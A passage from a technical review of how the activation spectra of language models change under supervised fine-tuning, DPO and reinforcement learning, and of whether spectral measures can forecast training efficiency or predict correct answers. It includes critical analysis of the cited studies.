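Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage, and $\beta$ is a constant. Contrastive training of image networks, which earlier work had found to raise effective rank, uses a loss of the same form. However, the scores $r$ in contrastive training usually measure similarity between activations, so the loss pushes activations apart directly, whereas in DPO they depend on the probabilities of whole responses, which a model can change in many ways.

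### Solving a problem in many attempts

Li and colleagues then asked whether the contraction during RLVR makes a model's answers less diverse. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they generated $N = 512$ answers to each problem and counted the correct ones, $c$:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}$$

The ratio is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the 512 are all wrong. The final score is the average over all problems.

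A model can lead at one value of $k$ and trail at another. Suppose a test has two problems, and compare a model that has a small chance of solving either with one that is good at the first and can't solve the second:

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on both problems | 2% | 28% | 99% |
| 50% on one, 0% on the other | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Li and colleagues found a similar reversal on AMC-23, a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher at pass@16 than the DPO model it started from. At pass@256, both the DPO model and an intermediate RLVR checkpoint scored higher than the 2,400-step model. The researchers conclude that RLVR narrows the range of solutions a model explores, and suggest that a higher effective rank helps it search.

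Pass@256 depends heavily on rare successes. A problem with one correct answer among 512 samples scores about 3% on pass@16 but 50% on pass@256. If the checker tests only the final answer, some of these successes may be lucky guesses.

### Does a lower rank mean less diversity?

The evidence linking effective rank to diversity comes from one series of models, in which both fell during RLVR. RLVR was the last stage and differed from the earlier ones in both data and objective, so other changes could explain the fall in diversity. No one changed the spectrum directly to test its effect. If a higher rank improves search, pass@256 should have risen with rank during SFT and DPO, but the published comparison covers only the RLVR stage and its starting point.

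Effective rank describes how activations differ between input texts, whereas pass@k depends on how answers to the same problem differ, so one can change without the other. For instance, if every final-layer activation doubles in length, all the scores for the next token double. Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% then get about 69% and 31%, so the output becomes less varied. But every eigenvalue grows by the same factor, so the shares of variance and the effective rank stay the same.

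Reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model's output. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which applying it directly to pretrained checkpoints could improve both pass@1 and pass@k at higher $k$, whereas applying it after SFT tended to concentrate the output on fewer answers. The loss at pass@256 in Tülu 3.1 may therefore depend on the earlier training stages. *Capsule Lens* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether RLVR can extend what a model can solve, and that nearly all the evidence comes from outputs rather than activations.

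As with pretraining, a better test would train several copies of a model with RLVR and hold the effective rank steady in some of them. If pass@256 fell equally in all the copies, the contraction could not be the cause.

### Fine-tuning after longer pretraining

Li and colleagues also linked the higher rank after SFT to poorer performance on unfamiliar data. They took OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then measured the loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations and on a different dataset, AlpacaFarm.

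With longer pretraining, the loss on Anthropic-HH fell steadily. The evidence on AlpacaFarm is less clear because the paper describes the loss as increasing in the main text, leveling off in the main figure's caption, and leveling off or getting slightly worse in an appendix caption. The last description suggests at most a small loss of robustness.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH and another on AlpacaFarm, then used another language model to judge which copy gave better answers to a set of chat prompts. The Anthropic-HH copy won 14% of comparisons after short pretraining and 9% after long pretraining. They infer that models with longer pretraining, which also had a higher effective rank, respond more strongly to the choice of fine-tuning data.

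The win rate of the copies trained on Anthropic-HH could fall even if they improved, as long as the AlpacaFarm copies improved more. In a separate comparison, Anthropic-HH copies from late in pretraining won nearly 50% of the time against the final checkpoint fine-tuned on the same data, so their quality had levelled off. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a higher rank from the effects of other changes during pretraining.

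### Distance from the base model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how far layers of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct moved from their original state after training, which effective rank does not show. They compared models trained by SFT and by reinforcement learning that had reached similar accuracy on a new task. The test inputs were random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to that task. Their score, CKNNA, is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of texts that are close neighbours in both models.

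Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning but only 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The lower figure is more striking because Merchant and colleagues had found that BERT changed least on text unrelated to the task, although the two studies used different scores.

A similarity of 0.94 is consistent with the fall in effective rank that Li and colleagues saw during RLVR. Ordinary CKA, at least, can stay high while effective rank changes greatly. In the earlier example of a 768-wide layer, deleting 97% of the components left CKA at 0.987 but would cut the effective rank from about 152 to 14.

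Shenfeld and colleagues mainly studied forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. They found that reinforcement learning caused little forgetting, while SFT caused a lot. They looked for the best predictor of forgetting in an image network small enough that they could train hundreds of versions. The size of the change in activations was a rather poor predictor, explaining 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting. The KL divergence between the original and new output probabilities, measured on the new task, explained 96% in the image network and 71% in language models.

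They also found that the source of the training data matters more than the training method. Training only on the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, preserved earlier abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A preference method similar to DPO that used responses from outside the model behaved more like SFT. SFT on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning gave the same balance between learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning.

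This suggests another explanation for the Tülu results. SFT and DPO trained on a fixed set of responses, whereas RLVR trained on responses the model had just written. This change of data source could be why the effective rank began to fall, even if rewards had no special effect. Measuring the spectrum during SFT on a model's own correct answers would test this. If the rank fell there too, the data source would probably be the cause.

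### Evidence from other model families

Studies from 2026 extend the contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning to more models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. They focused on two faults, repeating the same text and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each fault, they selected feed-forward neurons whose activity distinguished responses with the fault from those without it, then found the few directions that captured most of the variation in these neurons. They compared these directions before and after training with

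$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_a^{\top} U_b \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are the $k$ orthonormal directions at each point. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal.

Supervised fine-tuning moved the subspaces considerably. Reinforcement learning largely preserved them but changed how often the activations entered the region linked to the fault, or how strongly that region affected the output. An average over all activations could easily hide this difference, because a few neurons contribute little to the variance of a whole layer.

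*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. It used crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn a shared dictionary of features for several models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced many features found almost only in the tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few. The proposed reason is that SFT prescribes every step of a response, whereas reinforcement learning rewards only a correct final answer, so the model can keep its own style of reasoning.

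*GRRR* (2026) found that when reinforcement learning follows SFT, it changes the weights in directions nearly orthogonal to the changes from SFT, which means it doesn't simply undo them. But two unrelated changes to large matrices would also be nearly orthogonal, so this result alone doesn't show that the two stages have distinct roles.

The studies of subspaces and features support the finding that SFT changes a model's internal representations more than reinforcement learning does. They provide much less support for the claim that SFT expands the spectrum and reinforcement learning contracts it, because the effective rank can rise or fall when a subspace moves or a model gains new features.

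## Spectra as a diagnostic of training runs and outputs, 2025-2026

Computing a spectrum requires only text and the activations a model produces when processing it, not labels or test questions. If the spectrum showed how well a model was learning, developers could use it to choose a design, stop an inefficient training run early or catch wrong answers. Researchers explored all three uses in 2025 and 2026, with mixed results.

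### How feed-forward layers use extra width

Feed-forward layers can hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. Developers usually set the width $D$ of the hidden layer by rule of thumb, at 4 times the model's width $d$ in GPT-2 and about 2.7 times in LLaMA.

*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) examines how many of the extra dimensions a model uses when its hidden layer is widened. Jha and Reagen trained Llama-style models of three sizes from scratch, each with eight hidden widths $D$ from $d$ to $8d$, and computed the spectrum of the hidden layer's activations. The effective rank and the participation ratio both grew roughly as a power of $D$, but at very different rates. The table shows how much each grows when the hidden layer becomes eight times as wide, according to the fitted curves.

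| Base model | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 6.1 times | 2.5 times |
| 130 million parameters | 9.2 times | 3.5 times |
| 250 million parameters | 6.1 times | 2.3 times |

The figures for the participation ratio are rough, because width explained only about a quarter of its variation in the smallest and largest models.

A spectrum that keeps its shape while its tail gets longer would produce a similar gap. If the eigenvalues fall as $1/i$, going from 512 to 4,096 dimensions raises the effective rank from 117 to 431 but the participation ratio only from 28 to 48. Jha and Reagen call the growth "tail-first" because a wider layer gains mostly low-variance directions and few dominant ones.

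They conclude that the best widths are narrower than those in common use and suggest pruning the tail. This follows only if low-variance directions contribute little, which was not true in Shai and colleagues' small transformers.

### Before and after the nonlinearity

The hidden layer applies a nonlinear function to each of its entries. The simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU is a smoother version. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) compared the spectra just before and just after this step, using the participation ratio, the entropy used to compute effective rank, and two other measures.

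Early enrichment measures how top-heavy a spectrum is. It compares the cumulative explained variance with the straight line that a flat spectrum would give:

$$\text{early enrichment} = \frac{2}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i - \frac{k}{D}\right)$$

Early enrichment is 0 for a flat spectrum and close to 1 when one direction holds all the variance. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the cumulative variance exceeds that of a flat spectrum by 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0. Early enrichment is twice the average of these differences, or 0.45. Economists use the same calculation, the Gini coefficient, to measure income inequality.

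Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two spectra differ. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be their shares of variance and $m_i$ the average of the two. Then

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

This is 0 for identical spectra and can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. It is about 0.11 between the four shares above and a flat spectrum. The measure pairs eigenvalues by rank, so it doesn't measure whether the nonlinearity has changed the principal components themselves.

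In a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on Python code, variance was concentrated in a few directions before the nonlinearity. It was spread more evenly afterward, with higher effective rank and participation ratio and lower early enrichment. Jha and Reagen's interpretation is that the nonlinearity returns variance to directions that had almost none.

Some of this change is unavoidable. The vector that enters the layer has $d$ dimensions, so after multiplication by a matrix its variance can occupy at most $d$ of the $D$ directions. When $D = 4d$, early enrichment before the nonlinearity is therefore at least 0.75. The nonlinearity removes this limit by bending the cloud of activations. If all the activations lie on a straight line through the origin, for example, ReLU folds the line into two half-lines at right angles. If the values follow a bell curve and the two half-lines have equal scale,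 the participation ratio rises from 1 to about 1.64. A layer with random weights would have the same effect, so the increase alone doesn't show that the model has learned to spread its variance.

Comparisons between designs are more informative. When Jha and Reagen removed normalisation from the model, the GELU nonlinearity hardly changed the spectrum in the first six layers, where early enrichment stayed near 1. With ReLU and a variant of it, the participation ratio rose by a factor of 20 to 300 in the first two layers. The ReLU model also predicted text better, with a perplexity of 2.99 against 3.22 for GELU. With normalisation, GELU was slightly better, at 2.71 against 2.77.

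But using more directions doesn't always improve perplexity. Jha and Reagen also tried different constraints on the feed-forward weights of a model without normalisation. One constraint raised the participation ratio above 600 but gave a perplexity of 3.12, while another gave a ratio of about 200 and a better perplexity of 3.00.

### The effect of the optimiser

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, a common choice, rescales the update for each weight individually, while Muon computes the update from the gradient of a whole weight matrix. If the gradient has the singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, an idealised Muon update is proportional to $UV^{\top}$, which gives every singular direction equal strength. Dion is a related method.

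Jha and Reagen trained a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 separately with AdamW, Muon and Dion. Under AdamW, early-layer activations collapsed into a few directions before the nonlinearity. The nonlinearity raised the participation ratio many times, but in early and middle layers the ratio remained lower than under Muon. Muon kept the variance widely spread from the start, so the nonlinearity changed the spectrum much less. Dion fell in between. Jha and Reagen describe the nonlinearity as repairing the spectrum under AdamW and refining it under Muon.

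Muon also gave the best perplexity, followed by Dion and then AdamW. The participation ratio ranked them in the same order in the middle layers, but not in the early ones. Jha and Reagen take the middle-layer match as an explanation for Muon's success. This is weak evidence, because a random ranking of three optimisers has a one-in-six chance of being in the right order, and there were many layers to choose from.

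### Correlations with loss

Jha and Reagen propose using these measures to monitor training. Over the checkpoints of a single run, the entropy and participation ratio before the nonlinearity correlated at -0.97 to -0.99 with the loss on held-out text. Like Li and colleagues' correlations for SciQ accuracy, these may be high only because both quantities change steadily during training.

They also compared GPT-2 models with eight hidden widths. The final entropy and participation ratio after the GELU nonlinearity each had a correlation of about -1.00 with final perplexity. Width alone could explain this, because widening a layer adds parameters, which lower perplexity, and dimensions, which raise both measures.

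Jha and Reagen suggest that developers could rank designs by their spectra after short training runs. But their comparison of widths uses spectra from the end of training, so it doesn't test whether early spectra would give the same ranking.

### Equal loss with different spectra

Liu and colleagues tested early forecasts in *Spectral Lens*. They used modded-NanoGPT, a public project whose contributors have made a small GPT-2-style model train faster through a series of variants, each keeping the earlier changes. Liu and colleagues trained mostly 12-layer models, but also some with 36 or 48 layers and up to 3.57 billion parameters.

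They trained each variant with several batch sizes, tuned the learning rate for each batch size and counted the tokens needed to reach a target loss. For the 12-layer models, the batches ranged from about 65,000 to 2.1 million tokens. They computed the spectra on about 34 million tokens of held-out text, enough to keep sampling error small for a model only 768 dimensions wide.

Runs with different batch sizes had different spectra in the final layer even at the same loss. Three runs that differed only in their random seed had nearly identical spectra, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. The differences also appeared with Adam, though they were larger with Muon. Liu and colleagues suggest that small batches produce noisy gradients, and that Muon gives the noisy directions as much weight as the useful ones. But the learning rate and the number of updates varied along with batch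 size, so the experiment doesn't isolate batch size as the cause.

Li and colleagues' three phases of pretraining were clearest at intermediate batch sizes. With very small or very large batches, the effective rank often moved in only one direction or changed little. The phases therefore depend more on training settings than the OLMo and Pythia results suggested.

Liu and colleagues also used spectra to classify the changes that had made modded-NanoGPT faster. They examined gradients as well as activations, computing one gradient for each text, stacking these as the rows of a matrix and taking its singular values. Using separate tables for the input embeddings and output vectors mainly changed the activation spectrum, while restricting attention to a window of nearby tokens mainly changed the gradient spectrum. Changes that mostly reduced computing time had smaller effects on the activations.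 These results don't establish that the spectral changes caused the faster learning.

### Forecasting efficiency from the tail

Liu and colleagues measured the decay exponent early in training to forecast how many tokens a run would need. They fitted it only to the tail of the spectrum, using ranks 100 to 200 in the 12-layer models, 200 to 400 in the 36-layer models and 400 to 800 in the 48-layer models.

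A toy model explains why the window moves. Suppose a network has to learn many independent directions, and that the direction at rank $r$ will have variance proportional to $r^{-p}$ once the network has learned it. Later directions take longer, with a learning rate of $\eta r^{-q}$. After time $t$, the variance is

$$\lambda_r(t) \propto r^{-p}\left(1 - e^{-\eta t r^{-q}}\right)^2$$

For directions the network has already learned, the bracket is close to 1 and the decay exponent is $p$. For those it has barely begun to learn, the bracket is approximately $\eta t r^{-q}$, so the exponent is $p + 2q$. The slope changes around rank $(\eta t)^{1/q}$, so a fit measures the unlearned tail only if it uses ranks well beyond this point. Liu and colleagues expect larger models to learn more directions, which moves the change in slope to higher ranks.

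A flatter tail means a smaller $q$, so learning time rises less from earlier directions to later ones. Suppose two runs with $p = 1$ have made equal progress on direction 10. If $q$ is 0.5 in one, its tail exponent is 2 and direction 1,000 takes 10 times as long to learn as direction 10. If $q$ is 1 in the other, its exponent is 3 and direction 1,000 takes 100 times as long.

The experimental results matched this prediction. Within each variant, batch sizes with flatter early tails generally needed fewer tokens to reach the target loss. The rank correlation between the tail exponent and the number of tokens needed averaged 0.97 for the 12-layer variants and 0.95 for the larger models.

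### How much the forecast adds

These correlations are high partly because each one compares only a few runs. The larger models had four batch sizes each, and four items fall into perfect order by chance one time in 24. If three variants had a perfect order and a fourth had two neighbouring batch sizes swapped, the average would be 0.95. The 12-layer variants had six batch sizes, which lowers the chance of a perfect order to one in 720. Agreement across so many variants is unlikely to be luck, though the variants are not independent tests because they share most of their design.

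The forecast also depends on the layer, window and time chosen for the measurement. Besides changing the window with model size, Liu and colleagues used the deepest layer they had stored, because early and middle layers predicted poorly. In the 12-layer variants, the correlation usually peaked after about 20% of training. In three of them it was strongly negative at first, so a developer who measured too soon would have favoured the wrong batch sizes. In three others it later fell to about 0.5. If researchers choose the layer, window and time after seeing which ones work, the correlation will overstate how well the method would do on a new model.

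The theory doesn't fully cover the experiment either. It guarantees that the run with the flatter tail does better when both runs have made the same progress on a leading direction, but the experiment compared runs after the same number of tokens. A run with a flatter tail could still do worse if it learned everything more slowly.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison with early loss as a simple baseline. The run with the lowest loss after a fifth of training may well be the one that reaches the target first. Liu and colleagues don't report how well early loss predicts the result, although they used it to decide which runs to continue in their search for learning rates. The spectrum is useful for forecasting only if it adds information to the loss curve, which developers already have.

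### Disagreement about the best exponent

The finding that flatter tails are better seems to contradict earlier work by the same researchers. *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, a 2025 workshop abstract by Liu, Paquette and Sous, reported exponents below 1 that gradually rose across layers and fine-tuning. Larger exponents were associated with better generalisation.

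Both results could be true if one compares checkpoints within a run and the other compares different runs. Suppose the exponent rises from 0.8 to 1.0 in one run and from 0.9 to 1.1 in another. Each model improves as its exponent rises, but the model with the lower exponent may perform better throughout. This would also fit Li and colleagues' finding that SciQ accuracy and the exponent rose together over the checkpoints of a run.

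The difference could also come from the range of ranks used to fit the exponent. If a few leading directions gain variance, an exponent fitted to the whole spectrum rises even when the slope between ranks 100 and 200 stays the same. The measured outcomes also differ, and a model that reaches a target loss quickly won't necessarily generalise better by another measure. The abstract specifies neither the range of ranks nor the measure of generalisation, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

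An older idea is that the best exponent is close to 1. It draws on a 2019 neuroscience study by Stringer and colleagues, which reported that activity in the visual cortex of mice had an exponent near this value. In 2022, Agrawal and colleagues used the exponent to judge the quality of representations in networks that learn without labels. The value 1 is a mathematical boundary because the total variance approaches a limit as the number of dimensions grows only if the exponent is above 1. But a real layer has a fixed number of dimensions, so nothing changes abruptly at 1.

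Assuming that the best exponent is 1 does not reconcile the two studies. If it were, larger exponents would help below 1 and smaller ones would help above it. But for one of the model sizes that Liu and colleagues plotted in *Spectral Lens*, the early exponents ran from about 0.80 to 0.95, and smaller exponents (flatter tails) still went with better results.

Language models probably have no single best exponent, since the value depends on the layer, the ranks and the stage of training. It also depends on whether researchers fit eigenvalues or singular values, since an eigenvalue exponent of 1 corresponds to a singular value exponent of 0.5.

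### Predicting correct answers

In *The Spectral Geometry of Thought*, Liu (2026) reports that the decay exponent can perfectly predict whether a model will solve a reasoning problem.

Liu gave 200 problems to each of six models. For each problem, he centred the activations of the tokens at a given layer and fitted a decay exponent to their singular values. A simple classifier then used the exponents to separate correct from incorrect answers. The classifier's score, called AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, and ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect classifier.

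| Model | Problems solved | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56% | 0.995 |
| Phi-2 | 27% | 0.974 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29% | 0.947 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36% | 0.945 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0% | 0.500 |

Pythia solved no problems, so the classifier had nothing to separate. Each of the other models' scores is the best from four groups of layers, which inflates the scores somewhat.

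A more serious problem is that the classifier may have learned to recognise easy problems. Liu used five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly training the classifier on 160 problems and testing it on the other 40 until every problem had been tested, so the training and test sets contained the same kinds of problems. If a model solves nearly all problems of one kind and hardly any of another, the classifier only has to tell the two kinds apart. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with this, because the AUC was already 0.937 at layer 0, where the model has done almost no processing.

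Text length could also separate correct answers from wrong ones. Liu limited responses to 200 tokens, and a response that reached this limit before giving its final answer would presumably count as wrong. The fitted exponent depends on length because the fit uses one singular value per token.

Centring makes this dependence worse because it forces the token vectors to add up to zero, which makes the last singular value zero apart from rounding error. Liu describes a fit that includes every singular value, and on a logarithmic scale this last one would be an extreme outlier. If rounding left it 100,000 times smaller than the trend in the others implied, it would raise the exponent by about 0.13 for 100 tokens but only 0.06 for 200. That difference is as large as the average gap Liu reports for Qwen2.5-7B, where the exponent was 0.94 for correct answers and 1.01 for incorrect ones. He doesn't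 report how well length or problem type alone would predict correctness.

The classifier did not repeat its perfect score on new kinds of problems. On 40 problems about code, everyday reasoning, multi-step mathematics and logic, the AUC was 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B. With 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers, random guessing would typically give an AUC within 0.09 of 0.5, so neither result is clearly different from chance.

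The paper also contradicts itself about the direction of the effect. The main text associates correct answers with lower exponents, but an appendix reports higher exponents for correct answers in late layers, on both the original and the new problems.

Liu's related claim that reasoning produces a flatter spectrum than recalling facts has similar weaknesses. In his token-by-token analysis, the factual prompts had 7 and 10 tokens and the reasoning prompts had 46 to 71, so length may explain much of the difference. The main table's columns for reasoning and factual tasks also appear to be mislabelled, because in all 11 rows they differ by the amount the paper elsewhere gives as the change from prompt to response.

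Researchers could test whether the spectrum reveals anything about reasoning by having a model answer each problem many times and comparing correct and incorrect answers of equal length to the same problem. The classifier could no longer succeed by recognising easy problems or short responses.
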